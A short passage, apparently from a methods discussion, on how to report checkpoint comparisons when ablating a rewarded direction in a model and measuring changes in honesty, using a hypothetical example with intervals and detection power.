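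A calibrated comparison of checkpoints supports a more useful claim within those limits. For example, researchers could report that ablating the rewarded direction at layer 20 lowered honesty by 20 points before training and by 2 points afterwards, with an interval for the 18-point difference that excludes zero. If they found no clear change, they could report the smallest loss their test would have detected 80% of the time, and note that it could easily have missed smaller ones.
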